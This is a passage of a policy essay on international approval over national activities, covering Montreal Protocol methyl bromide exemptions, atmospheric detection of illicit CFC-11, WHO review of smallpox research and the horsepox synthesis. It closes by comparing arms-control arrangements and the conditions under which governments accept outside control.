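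No country has ever been outvoted under the Montreal Protocol. In July 2026 the members disagreed over one committee seat, and the head of the treaty's secretariat hoped to avoid what would have been the Protocol's first vote, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). The members agreed without voting. The threat of a vote may have made reluctant governments readier to compromise, but there is no evidence of how a powerful country would behave after losing one.

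Adjustments have nevertheless tightened the limits a great deal. The 1987 text only required members to halve CFC use by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to end it in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. They also added methyl bromide in 1992, with a freeze at 1991 levels. In 1995 they set 2010 as the date for industrial countries to stop using it, and in 1997 they moved that date up to 2005.

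The 1997 change placed little burden on the United States, because its own rules would have ended production in 2001. In 1998 Congress gave American growers more time by moving the domestic deadline from 2001 to 2005, the Protocol's new date. It also barred the EPA from setting a schedule stricter than the Protocol's as it stood on 21 October 1998. If the members had tightened the methyl bromide schedule again, the EPA could not have followed them without a new law.

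### An American request, step by step

The first American exemption request for methyl bromide took more than two and a half years, from the call for applications to the final rule. The D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006) describes the steps.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2002 | The EPA invites users to apply for 2005 and 2006 |
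| February 2003 | The United States nominates about 10,000 tonnes for 16 uses |
| 2003 | Two international expert bodies review it and advise the members |
| November 2003 | The members deadlock at their annual meeting |
| March 2004 | A special meeting grants 8,942 tonnes |
| December 2004 | The EPA issues its rule, days before the ban starts |

EPA biologists and economists first decided which applications to put forward. An expert committee on methyl bromide and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, which advises the protocol's members on substitutes, could recommend cuts, but only the members could decide.

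The deadlock arose partly because the United States asked for more methyl bromide for 2005, the first year of the ban, than it could lawfully make or import the year before. In 2003 and 2004 the Protocol limited each industrial country to 30% of its 1991 consumption, and the American request came to about 39%. Other governments, notably in the European Union, resisted the request.

The March 2004 compromise set separate limits on use and new supply. The United States could use 8,942 tonnes, about 35% of the 1991 level. It could make or import 7,659 tonnes of this, almost exactly 30%, and had to take the other 1,283 from stocks. The other members had prevented an increase in new American supply, but the limit in the first year of the ban was the same as before.

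### Complaints from growers and environmentalists

American growers and millers thought the process treated them badly. At a hearing published as the House Committee on Government Reform's *Methyl Bromide* (2006), Michelle Castellano, a Californian flower grower, said the international committee cut requests without scientific grounds, assuming that an alternative that worked in one region would work in another. James Bair of the North American Millers' Association, whose members fumigate flour mills, objected that users could not appeal the cuts. He also said negotiators made the real decisions in private, and that he and Castellano had been thrown out of meetings.

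William Wehrum, a senior EPA official, told the same hearing that the United States had consistently received over 90% of what it requested, so by that measure the foreign veto took away very little.

David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), the environmental group that sued the EPA, thought the members had been far too generous. In 2003, all American users together had used nearly 25% less than the EPA said critical users alone would need in 2005. If he was right, the members could have cut the exemptions much further without hurting users who had no alternative. He cited a calculation by Sasha Madronich, who had helped develop the EPA's risk model, that the 2005 exemptions would cause more than ten deaths from skin cancer in the United States. Bair thought the problem was much smaller. He testified that the amount approved for 2006 was about 0.3% of the ozone-depleting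 potential of all sources when the Protocol was negotiated.

A bill before Congress would have let Americans use methyl bromide regardless of the Protocol. Diane Watson, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, described it as a threat to be used if the Protocol's members refused American requests. It never became law, but other governments had to consider that a refusal might push the United States into breaking the treaty. That risk probably helped the American negotiators, though we can't tell how much of the 90% it accounts for.

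### From thousands of tonnes to none

The exemptions then shrank, as the approved American quantities show.

| Year | American critical uses approved (tonnes) | Share of 1991 consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 8,942 | 35% |
| 2006 | about 8,000 | 32% |
| 2007 | 6,749 | 26% |
| 2016 | 235 | 1% |

The 2016 exemption was for Californian strawberries and cured pork. The United States has not asked for another since.

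For 2025 the members exempted only Canada, which got 2.85 tonnes of methyl bromide for strawberry runners, the young plants that nurseries sell to growers. Canada promised not to nominate any use for 2026, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*. Its regulator has also cancelled the use of methyl bromide to fumigate soil before planting, according to a farm news report, *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025). Unless another government applies late, the critical-use exemptions have ended.

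Countries may still use methyl bromide to treat goods for quarantine and before shipment without asking the other members, as Health Canada (2024) notes in its review of the pesticide. Such treatment has used roughly 10,000 tonnes a year worldwide, more than the exemption the United States received for critical uses in 2005. Governments kept these uses outside the ban because importing countries often demand fumigation to keep out foreign pests.

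Substitutes improved during these years, and users had to justify their need again every year or so. The record doesn't show which mattered more, but the annual application gave the other members a regular chance to ask for smaller exemptions, which a single permanent exemption would not have done.

### Why an American court would not enforce the members' decisions

NRDC sued the EPA over the 2005 rule. The Protocol's members had said that countries should take stocks of methyl bromide into account and minimise use. NRDC argued that the EPA had allowed the full 7,659 tonnes of new production without subtracting all the stocks, let growers with no exemption use the stocks, and never checked whether 8,942 tonnes was the minimum feasible use. The agency would not disclose how much companies had stored, but it appeared from the record to be at least as much as the whole allowance for 2005.

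The court in Washington first dismissed the case because it thought the risk to NRDC's members was trivial, but it changed its mind in August 2006. Estimates before the court put each person's lifetime risk of developing a nonfatal skin cancer because of the rule at between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 129,000. That meant two to four cases among NRDC's nearly half a million members. The court found this enough for NRDC to bring a lawsuit, but then ruled against it on the main question.

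American law let the EPA grant exemptions only if they were consistent with the Protocol. NRDC argued that the Protocol left the terms of exemptions to its members' later decisions, so those decisions limited the EPA's authority. Courts avoid readings that raise constitutional problems where they can, and the D.C. Circuit saw such a problem here. If the decisions were American law, Congress had either given lawmaking power to an international body or let that body change a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent.

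The court therefore called the exemption clause an "agreement to agree" and treated decisions made under it as political commitments that other governments could enforce only through negotiation. As an example, it said that if the United States signed a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel, and diplomats later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, nobody would think they had changed American law. The treaty members' conduct supported this reading. They had met in July 2005, after the EPA's rule took effect, and approved exemptions for 2006 without rebuking the United States or starting the treaty's procedure against countries that break the rules.

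*Unconstitutionally Limiting Congressional Treaty Power* (Cotter 2008), a law student's comment, argues that the court got this wrong. Cotter points out that the fuel treaty in the example neither mentioned speed limits nor banned anything, whereas the Protocol banned methyl bromide and left the members to decide the exceptions. This is a good objection. He also relies on a clause that makes decisions "binding on all Parties", but that clause covers adjustments, and both sides in the case agreed that the exemption decisions were not adjustments.

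The ban was in the Clean Air Act, so the ruling did not weaken it. A company that made more methyl bromide than its EPA quota was still breaking American law. The EPA had also kept to the total tonnage the members had agreed on. But after the ruling, American courts would not stop the government from ignoring the conditions the members had attached to that tonnage.

The opinion doesn't settle what would happen if the EPA allowed, say, 12,000 tonnes after the members had agreed to 8,942. This would seem to breach the treaty's text, which Congress had written into American law, but the court also said that the members' decisions were not law. One of the three judges, Harry Edwards, wrote separately to stress that the holding was limited and did not decide whether an international court's rulings would bind the United States.

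An international approval body would therefore have the most effect in the United States if Congress first banned the activity and an American regulator then wrote each of the body's decisions, with its conditions, into a domestic licence that companies had to obey. If the government departed from a decision, other countries could protest or use whatever penalties the treaty allowed, but could not rely on American courts to enforce it. The same would probably be true of a treaty on AI training.

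After the ruling, the EPA allowed 9.48 million pounds (about 4,300 tonnes) of new methyl bromide production and imports for 2007, although companies would hold well over 12 million pounds in stock at the end of 2006, according to NRDC's *Bush Admin. Refuses to Stop Production or "Black Market" in Methyl Bromide* (2006). NRDC had just lost the case, but its press release cites the EPA's own stock figures.

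### Why governments accepted

The members had good reasons to accept binding limits, most clearly for CFCs. A few chemical companies made nearly all the world's supply, and DuPont alone made about a quarter, so a government could control production by regulating a handful of factories instead of millions of refrigerator owners.

Substitutes for CFCs were also feasible. DuPont had studied them in the 1970s, resumed the work in 1986, and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. American producers expected their government to restrict CFCs anyway, so they preferred a treaty that also restricted their foreign competitors.

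The Protocol's benefits to the United States were much larger than its costs. In 1988 the EPA estimated that it would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3,575 billion, in 1985 dollars, mostly from avoided deaths. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, it would have paid the same and gained about $1,363 billion. These sums depend on forecasts to 2165 and on the value the EPA put on a life, but the benefits of acting alone would have covered the cost even if they had been 60 times smaller. Wehrum told Congress in 2006 that the Protocol would save 6.3 million American lives by 2165.

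The United States had a reason to cut CFCs whatever other countries did. It also had little to lose if one of them cheated, because a small amount of illegal CFCs would slightly harm the ozone layer but not endanger American security. A country that stops making a weapon may be in much greater danger if its rival secretly continues.

The treaty made it costly to stay out. Members may not buy or sell the listed chemicals with non-members, and the rules extend to some products that contain them, such as refrigerators. In 1997 the members also banned trade in methyl bromide with countries that had not accepted controls on it. The members can also use trade limits to punish one of their own. In November 2025 they suspended North Korea's right to trade in a group of listed chemicals, the first such suspension, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).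 North Korea has little trade to lose, and the members would find it much harder to do this to the United States or China.

Developing countries could delay the main cuts by ten years and had until 2015 to stop using methyl bromide. China and India had refused to join the original treaty, arguing that rich countries had caused the problem. In 1990 the members set up a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs of complying, with $240 million for its first three years, a third of which depended on China and India joining. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

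The fund has since grown, and governments provided a record $965 million for 2024 to 2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The Protocol's experts estimated that the fund would need $1.28 billion to $1.76 billion for the next three years, mostly to replace refrigerant gases. In November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years. Some rich countries had argued that the last round far exceeded what developing countries needed. Poorer members disagree, and if the fund falls short they will have less reason to keep to the limits.

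Methyl bromide lacked some of these advantages. The American government had spent about $200 million on research by 2006 without finding a substitute that worked for every crop, and American growers competed with Mexican ones who faced no ban until 2015. Yet the United States accepted foreign approval of its exemptions year after year, probably because they covered most of what its growers asked for, and because rejecting the system outright would have endangered a treaty worth far more to Americans than methyl bromide.

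### CFC-11: detecting a cheat from the air

The Protocol has no inspectors. Each country reports its own production and trade, and scientists measure the gases in the air at stations around the world. These measurements provide an independent check on the reports, because the gases mix through the whole atmosphere within a year or two.

CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, provided the hardest test. Countries had reported almost no production since 2010, but old buildings and refrigerators still leaked it, so nobody expected emissions to be zero. Scientists estimate emissions by comparing two numbers:

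emissions = yearly change in the amount in the air + yearly natural loss

The air held about 5 million tonnes, and sunlight destroys about a fiftieth of that, or 100,000 tonnes, each year. If the total falls by 46,000 tonnes in a year, 54,000 tonnes must have entered the air. If it falls by only 33,000 tonnes, emissions must have been 67,000 tonnes.

In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported in *Nature* that annual emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes (give or take about 5,000) since 2012. The team concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again, and measurements in Hawaii suggested the source was in eastern Asia. That July the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that Chinese foam makers had admitted using it because it was cheap.

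In 2019 another team used stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60% of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Protocol's experts estimated that the illegal factories might have made 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year, more than was emitted, because most CFC-11 stays in the foam at first. China inspected factories and closed some illegal producers, but said it had found only small quantities. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level.

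Scientists therefore caught a large violation without entering a factory, and the emissions stopped. But they took about six years to notice it, and they could trace the source only because some monitoring stations happened to be downwind. Other regions still have no suitable stations. The breach was also commercial, and a government making the gas for its own use might not have closed the factories after foreign scientists published their findings.

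The Protocol now faces a similar puzzle with HFC-23, a strong greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make a common refrigerant. In 2025 the treaty's scientists found that emissions inferred from the air exceeded factory reports and estimates by 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes. They had found no new industry or source that could explain the gap. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, some delegates questioned the point of asking for another updated report, while others stressed the size of the gap.

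## Smallpox virus research: experiments approved by an international committee

The United States and Russia hold the only declared stocks of live smallpox virus. Since 1999 both governments have asked for permission to experiment with it, and their scientists may use it only in projects that the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, has approved on the advice of an expert committee. The United States left the WHO in January 2026.

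### How two laboratories came to hold the virus

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century (Asher, 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*). A worldwide vaccination campaign ended it, and the last person to catch it naturally fell ill in Somalia in 1977. In 1978, a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham, in England, caught the disease and died.

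Her death helped the WHO persuade laboratories to give up their samples. About 75 laboratories had held the virus in the mid-1970s. Most destroyed their stocks or sent them to one of two approved sites, and by 1984 only the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and an institute in Moscow acknowledged having any. In 1994 Russia moved its collection to VECTOR, a virus research centre near Novosibirsk in Siberia, apparently without asking the WHO first. The WHO later accepted the new site.

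The WHO's power to refuse experiments covers only the smallpox stocks that governments have declared, and others may exist. In 2014 American officials found 16 old vials in a government laboratory in Maryland, six of which contained live smallpox virus, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019). Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons program who moved to the United States in 1992, said the Soviet Union had produced smallpox as a weapon in the 1980s. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Box the Pox* (2024) notes that Moscow never provided evidence of having destroyed all of it. Michael Osterholm, an American epidemiologist, thinks North Korea may have the virus too, according to CIDRAP News' *National Academies report says US not ready for intentional, accidental smallpox outbreak*.

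### Approval as the price of keeping the virus

The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of the WHO's member states, long intended to destroy the last stocks of smallpox virus. It let target dates in 1993 and 1995 pass, and in 1996 it set a new deadline of June 1999. Two months before that deadline, President Clinton decided the United States should keep its stock, after a panel of American scientists concluded researchers would need it to develop drugs against smallpox. Russia also wanted to keep its collection, while many other governments still wanted both destroyed.

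The compromise of May 1999 let the two countries keep the virus until 2002 at the latest, for research only. A new group of experts, now called the Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research, would advise the WHO on what research was needed, if any, and inspectors would visit both laboratories. (Variola is the scientific name of the smallpox virus.)

In May 2002, a few months after anthrax sent by post killed five Americans, the Assembly allowed the stocks to remain without setting a new date for destroying them. The two countries had previously been required to destroy the virus unless the Assembly voted to extend the deadline, but now they could keep it unless the Assembly agreed to destroy it, which it has not done since. In 2024 the Assembly endorsed keeping the virus and planned its next review for 2029, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

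The United States and Russia accepted review to avoid a ban, as Iran did with its purchasing channel and American growers did with methyl bromide. But the threat to them was weaker, because the World Health Assembly could not take the virus away. Defying it would mainly have hurt their reputations. Review also gave each country some assurance about what the other was doing. The research was small and medical, so having an experiment rejected would have done them little harm.

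### How an experiment gets approved

Scientists at one of the two sites write a proposal explaining what they want to do and why they can't use a safer virus. A scientific subcommittee reviews it and the full committee makes a recommendation, but WHO staff give the approval. The committee then reports to the World Health Assembly. In 2018 the committee assessed ten projects already under way, and the staff approved them all.

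The committee votes every year on all work with the live virus, according to *Report on work with live variola virus*, a presentation by Hutson, the head of the CDC's poxvirus branch. A project therefore needs renewed support to continue. At the time of the presentation, the CDC had eight approved projects, mostly to test vaccines, drugs and diagnostic kits. It was expected to show first that an experiment had given convincing results with related viruses, such as the one that causes mpox.

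Hutson gives an example of why related material may not be enough. The CDC was adapting an automated test to detect smallpox in remote clinics. The test detected the virus's purified DNA but missed the whole virus, because the machine failed to extract the DNA. Adding another liquid solved the problem. Without the real virus, the CDC might not have found the error until an outbreak.

The WHO also inspects both laboratories, in principle every two years, and publishes the reports after removing sensitive details. Its inspectors have made scores of recommendations to the CDC, on matters such as staff training and checks on pressure suits. Inspections are sometimes late. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists no visit to VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023, a gap that the pandemic only partly explains.

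Inspectors check the safety of the laboratories and are not well placed to catch a forbidden experiment. According to WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections*, they usually come during maintenance shutdowns so they can enter areas that are hard to reach while people are handling live virus. They can read records and question staff, but they see little of the research itself.

### The request to alter the virus

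The hardest decision the committee has faced was whether to let scientists genetically modify the virus. After the committee met in late 2002, the WHO appointed a technical subcommittee to consider four questions, two of which proved contentious.

One question was whether scientists should be allowed to insert a marker gene, such as the gene for green fluorescent protein, into the smallpox virus. Infected cells would glow, so a machine could quickly detect whether a drug had stopped the virus from spreading. The other was whether they should be allowed to put smallpox genes into related viruses, so they could study those genes without handling the smallpox virus itself.

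The subcommittee was ready to allow both kinds of experiment, on conditions set out in the WHO (2004) report of the November 2003 meeting. Scientists who wanted to use a marker would have to give compelling reasons, provide a detailed analysis showing that it would not change how the virus behaved, and destroy the altered virus as soon as possible afterwards. Scientists working with related viruses could add only one smallpox gene at a time.

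The full committee agreed that both kinds of experiment would speed up research. But several members thought the questions went beyond the subcommittee's expertise, and an added gene might make a milder virus more dangerous. So the committee asked the WHO's biosafety advisers, and then a more senior committee on smallpox and related viruses, to consider the matter.

A year later the committee itself voted for the marker. Its chairman, the British virologist Geoffrey Smith, said in Walgate's *Gene manipulation for variola?* that the marker would make drug screening 10 to 100 times faster and shorten the time staff spent in the laboratory. Neither he nor the WHO would say who had made the proposal. According to Miller's *7 recommendations on smallpox*, the committee also supported letting laboratories around the world work with pieces of smallpox DNA up to a fifth of the virus's full length.

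Donald Henderson, who had led the eradication campaign, thought that the less anyone manipulated the virus, the better. Campaign groups, including the Sunshine Project and the Third World Network, lobbied governments to refuse. They argued that scientists did not need an altered virus to find drugs, and that approving a harmless marker would make it easier to ask for riskier changes.

In May 2005, the Assembly's members did not block the marker, but they sent the plan to put smallpox genes into other viruses back to the committee. Neither laboratory appears to have made the marked virus. The rules then became stricter, and the WHO's recommendations, as revised in 2016, forbid all genetic engineering of the smallpox virus. Hutson's presentation lists related viruses with smallpox genes as "not permitted by WHO".

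The refusal seems to have done little harm. Tecovirimat, which in 2018 became the first drug approved for smallpox, was found using related viruses, without glowing smallpox. Refusing might have been harder if the marker had been the only route to a drug.

This is the clearest case so far of an international body preventing research that scientists in a powerful country wanted to do. The governments in the Assembly were more cautious than their expert advisers, who had expressed serious doubts about the experiments but accepted them within a year.

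### How binding the decisions are

Under the WHO's rules, any research with live smallpox virus requires its prior permission. But the Assembly's resolutions on smallpox are recommendations and do not legally bind member states. The committee is also advisory, although in practice the WHO can grant or refuse permission, according to Talk With Rattan's *Trump’s W.H.O. Exit Throws Smallpox Defenses Into Upheaval* (2025), a republished news report. The WHO could withdraw a laboratory's status as one of its collaborating centres or criticise it publicly, but it could not close the laboratory.

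The WHO wants governments to write its rules into national law. American law makes it a crime to produce or possess the smallpox virus, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. But it exempts work authorised by the secretary of health, whose department includes the CDC, and does not require the WHO's consent. So a government laboratory that ignored a refusal from the WHO, with the secretary's authorisation, would face only other countries' displeasure.

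Neither country is publicly known to have gone ahead with an experiment after the committee refused it. They have been slower to follow advice about their collections. The committee had recommended destroying hybrids of smallpox and animal viruses, but by November 2003 the CDC still had not destroyed them. The committee repeated its recommendation, with one member dissenting, and asked the WHO to raise the matter with the responsible authorities.

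In other respects the Americans accepted outside supervision of their stocks. WHO staff and a member of the committee watched them destroy the vials found in Maryland. This suggests that officials valued the committee's good opinion, but it doesn't show what they would do if the committee blocked something they considered vital.

### Are the reviewers too close to the scientists?

Critics say the committee favours the researchers it supervises, and the 2003 list of participants provides some evidence for this. The 18 members included the director of VECTOR and the head of the CDC's infectious disease centre. Six of the 11 outside advisers worked for the CDC, VECTOR or the American army institute that was infecting monkeys with the virus. Inger Damon, who used to run the CDC's poxvirus work, joined the committee in 2018, according to a biography published by the US National Academies.

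In response to the complaint, the Assembly asked the WHO's director-general in 2007 to review the committee's membership so that it would include more public health experts and people from developing countries, and to make sure that members had no conflicts of interest.

The critics also argue that the virus was supposed to be kept only until the essential research was finished, but new reasons to keep it have always appeared. According to Asher, a review commissioned by the WHO in 2010 concluded that the stocks served no essential public health purpose. In 2018 most of the committee thought that, beyond the studies already approved, live virus was no longer needed to develop safer vaccines. Yet in late 2023 the CDC received approval for a new project on an mRNA vaccine. The People's Health Movement (PHM), a network of health campaigners, still calls for the stocks to be destroyed.

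Defenders reply that very few people understand the virus well enough to judge an experiment, and most of them have worked with it. The committee has also disagreed with the laboratories, for example over the CDC's hybrid viruses, and its reports record dissent. Circumstances also changed during the mpox outbreak that began in 2022, when some vaccinated people still fell ill and the CDC found resistance to tecovirimat in a small share of treated patients. Both are good reasons to look for other vaccines and drugs.

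I'd expect any expert committee to have this problem, however carefully its members declare their interests.

 The Assembly's refusal in 2005 suggests a partial remedy, which is to let governments without a laboratory of their own make the final decision.

### The American exit

On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO, and a week later the government told the CDC to stop working with it. The departure became official a year later. The CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (22 January 2026) states that the United States will deal with the WHO only as far as necessary to complete the withdrawal, and does not mention smallpox.

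On 12 March 2026, 20 senators wrote to the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio. In the letter, published by Senator Kaine's office (2026), they asked whether the United States would still recognise the WHO's role in inspecting the American stocks, and whether CDC staff could still join inspections in Russia. Neither department appears to have answered in public.

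A WHO team still inspected the Atlanta laboratory from 27 April to 1 May, slightly earlier than planned. According to the WHO's summary (2026), the team found nothing that needed immediate correction, but it identified areas for improvement and asked for a follow-up plan. The United States had left the WHO three months before and gave no public explanation for admitting the inspectors.

It is much less clear who now reviews the experiments. In June 2026 the latest committee report on the WHO's website was from November 2024. The 2025 report may just be late, but no public source confirms that the committee has voted on American projects since the withdrawal. American safety rules for dangerous germs still apply in Atlanta, but foreign governments have no say in them.

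The committee may also have less work to review. In April 2026 the CDC paused its testing for poxviruses, and its poxvirus team no longer had anyone equipped to handle cases, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Gay City News' *CDC pauses testing for mpox*. The CDC called the pause part of a routine review and expected some tests to resume within weeks.

Thomas Frieden, a former CDC director, warned in 2025 that the United States would need to belong to the WHO to inspect VECTOR, the Russian laboratory. WHO inspectors visited VECTOR in November 2025, but the United States will have no vote in the WHO by the time of the next visit. David Evans, a Canadian virologist who has twice inspected the CDC's laboratory, doubted that leaving the WHO would make a leak more likely. He thought the arrangement was useful mainly because it kept people talking and gave each side some idea of what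 the other was doing.

### Horsepox and the end of the monopoly

Evans also did the experiment that most weakened the system, in which his team at the University of Alberta recreated horsepox, a smallpox relative thought to be extinct, from mail-order pieces of DNA. He reported the work to the WHO committee in 2016 and published it in January 2018. It took about six months and cost about $100,000, according to Defense One (2017).

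The team did not need the WHO's permission to make horsepox, because the WHO's rules cover only smallpox. But the two viruses are close relatives, and the genetic sequence of smallpox is public. The German virologist Gerd Sutter said, "If it's possible with horsepox, it's possible with smallpox" (quoted in Koblentz, 2020, *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose*).

Experts disagree about how many people could synthesize horsepox virus. The WHO committee concluded that the work had not required exceptional knowledge, much money or much time. Berger (2018), in *Policy case study synthesis of horsepox virus*, thought it took advanced skill and that probably only well-funded groups already experienced with poxviruses could repeat it. They disagree partly about whether to count prior experience. Evans had studied such viruses for decades, and the $100,000 did not include the cost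 of acquiring that experience. On Berger's view, terrorists would probably fail, but a government with a good virus laboratory might well succeed.

Before scientists could make smallpox virus, anyone who wanted it had to get it from an existing stock, so guarding two freezers did much to control access. Proposals to control AI through scarce computer chips rely on a similar bottleneck. Once scientists can make the virus, governments also have to watch the companies that sell DNA and the laboratories that buy it.

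The WHO had anticipated some of this. In 2003 its committee recommended that nobody make pieces of smallpox DNA longer than 500 base pairs (the "letters" of the genetic code) without the WHO's approval. The 2016 rules forbid attempts to produce live virus from DNA and allow only the two repositories to hold more than a fifth of the virus's genetic material. But these rules depend on national laws, and the WHO does not inspect DNA companies.

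The horsepox synthesis also changed the argument over destroying the stocks. Those who want to keep them can now argue that destruction would no longer remove the danger and that doctors may one day need drugs tested against the real virus, while those who want them destroyed can answer that scientists could recreate the virus if needed. The practical difficulty for the committee is that a government refused permission in Atlanta or Siberia might now make the virus somewhere else, where no inspector would know to look.

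## Which conditions recur across the cases

Governments have accepted some kinds of outside control and refused others. The five questions have these answers for ten arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who decides | If nobody decides | Does it bind the strongest states? | How to refuse or leave | First real test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | A new international authority | Dangerous work stays forbidden | Yes, but the United States would disarm last | The Soviet Union refused it | None |
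| IAEA safeguards | The IAEA's board, which can only report a state | The plant goes ahead | No, the five nuclear-weapon states choose which plants to offer | Three months' notice to leave the NPT | North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993 |
| Iran deal, 2015 | The countries in the deal | Listed purchases go ahead | No, the nuclear limits bound only Iran | The United States simply left in 2018 | The countries approved most purchases and rejected a handful |
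| Challenge inspection under the CWC | A council of 41 states | The inspection goes ahead | Yes, though American law lets the president refuse | 90 days' notice | No request in the first 25 years |
| Biological weapons protocol, 2001 | A new organisation of the members | Research goes ahead | It would have | The United States rejected the draft | None |
| Test ban treaty, 1996 | A council of 51 states votes on inspections | No inspection takes place | It would, but it is not in force | Not ratifying, or six months' notice | None |
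| American consent over nuclear fuel | The American government | Reprocessing stays forbidden, unless Washington has consented in advance | No, the United States holds the veto | Buying from another supplier | Japan got limited permission for its Tokai plant in 1977 |
| Limits on West German arms, 1954 | Two thirds of seven states, if NATO's commander agrees | The weapon stays forbidden | No, they bound only West Germany | No exit for 50 years | The seven allowed anti-tank missiles in 1958 |
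| Methyl bromide exemptions | All members of the Montreal Protocol | Production stays forbidden | Yes | A year's notice | The United States got most of its first request, after a deadlock |
| Smallpox experiments | The WHO and its member states | The experiment stays forbidden | Yes, only the United States and Russia have declared stocks | Leaving the WHO, or ignoring its advice | The member states held back one of two disputed proposals in 2005 |

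Outsiders have had a working veto over a whole activity in four of these arrangements: American-supplied nuclear fuel, West German arms, methyl bromide and smallpox research. Japan and West Germany accepted a veto from countries that supplied or protected them. The strongest states accepted one only over minor matters, such as methyl bromide, a pesticide, and the small medical research program on smallpox. None of the strongest states let outsiders block a weapon it wanted to keep or develop.

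Seven conditions might explain why governments accept outside control:

- The state has little left to lose by stopping.
- Outsiders can see violations without entering the country.
- The activity needs a scarce input that few suppliers control.
- Inspectors can do their work without learning other secrets.
- The reward for joining, or the penalty for staying out, is large.
- The strongest states are exempt.
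- Leaving is easy.

### Little left to lose

States most readily accept control over things they no longer want. Congress had ordered most American chemical weapons destroyed years before the CWC, the nuclear powers finished their tests before signing the test ban, and the makers of CFCs expected to have substitutes soon. By contrast, Stalin rejected the Baruch Plan, which would have denied him the bomb he was still building.

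The Senate's rejection of the test ban in 1999 counts against this explanation. The United States had not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, but many senators wanted to keep the option. The United States also refused the biological protocol, although it had given up biological weapons decades earlier. It had little to lose from the ban but much to lose from the inspections. Japan badly wanted its plant at Tokai but still accepted American limits on it, because it depended on the United States for fuel and defence.

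If states mostly accept terms that demand little of them, treaties will look more effective than they are. The economist Scott Barrett notes in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that governments have an excellent record of keeping treaty promises. They may do so to protect their reputations, or they may promise only what they would have done anyway. American cuts in CFCs partly fit the second explanation, since the EPA estimated that they would have been worth making even if no other country had made them. A long record of compliance is therefore weak evidence that a government would accept control over something it badly wants.

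### Checking a rival without exposing oneself

Two of the conditions, visibility from outside and inspection that protects other secrets, work together. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals spend money on arms races when they could negotiate the same result for less. Their answer is that inspections could dispel fears of secret cheating, but may also reveal things that help the other side attack the host or out-arm it.

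Let *p* be the probability that the rival detects cheating. It has to be high enough to deter the state from cheating, but inspection must not reveal so much that the rival would rather attack than keep the agreement. So an agreement that relies on inspectors is possible only if

p needed ≤ p safe

If the rival's own satellites and spies already detect enough, the state doesn't have to admit anyone.

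This example uses invented numbers and simplifies Coe and Vaynman's model by valuing later years as highly as the present. Two states have 100 points of value to divide. A war or arms race would destroy 20 of them, leaving the suspected state with 30 and its rival with 50. The suspected state can try to build a secret weapon, which uses up 2 points and has a 20% chance of working. If it works, the state ends up with 90.

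The most the rival can offer for honest behaviour is the state's 30 points plus the 20 that peace saves, or 50 in all. If the state cheats, it gets 90 when the weapon works, 30 when the weapon fails and the rival catches it, and 50 when the weapon fails and nobody notices. On average that comes to

0.2 × 90 + 0.8p × 30 + 0.8(1 − p) × 50 − 2 = 56 − 16p

Cheating doesn't pay if 56 − 16p is at most 50, so *p* must be at least 0.375.

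The upper limit depends on what the suspected state could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly, which is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 30 − 2 = 40 points. The state won't accept less than that from an agreement, so at most 60 points remain for the rival. If the inspectors' findings raised the rival's prospects in a war above 60, the rival would attack.

Say the rival's satellites alone detect 20% of cheating, and its prospects in a war start at 50. If they rise by 2 points for every ten percentage points of extra detection, they reach 60 when *p* is 0.7. That leaves room for an agreement. If they rise by 8 points instead, they reach 60 when *p* is only 0.325, which is less than the 0.375 needed, and no agreement is possible. (The exact minimum is a little higher, about 0.43 in the milder case, because a rival that inspection has strengthened can demand a larger share, which leaves less to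 reward honesty.)

Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in the 1920s and 1930s. The great powers limited battleships without inspectors, because battleships take years to build and spies could see them in the shipyard. They failed to limit armies and aircraft, which would have required inspectors. Britain resisted inspection partly because it would have revealed its weak defences, which the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". Governments could have made violations easier to see by banning all motor vehicles, but civilians needed them. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) describes the general dilemma of limiting a weapon without losing the civilian uses of the same technology.

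In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to abolish their land-based intermediate-range missiles. Washington had first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it couldn't accept them itself. The two sides settled on much narrower access, including a sensor at a factory gate that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

Iraq had stopped its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The security office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him.

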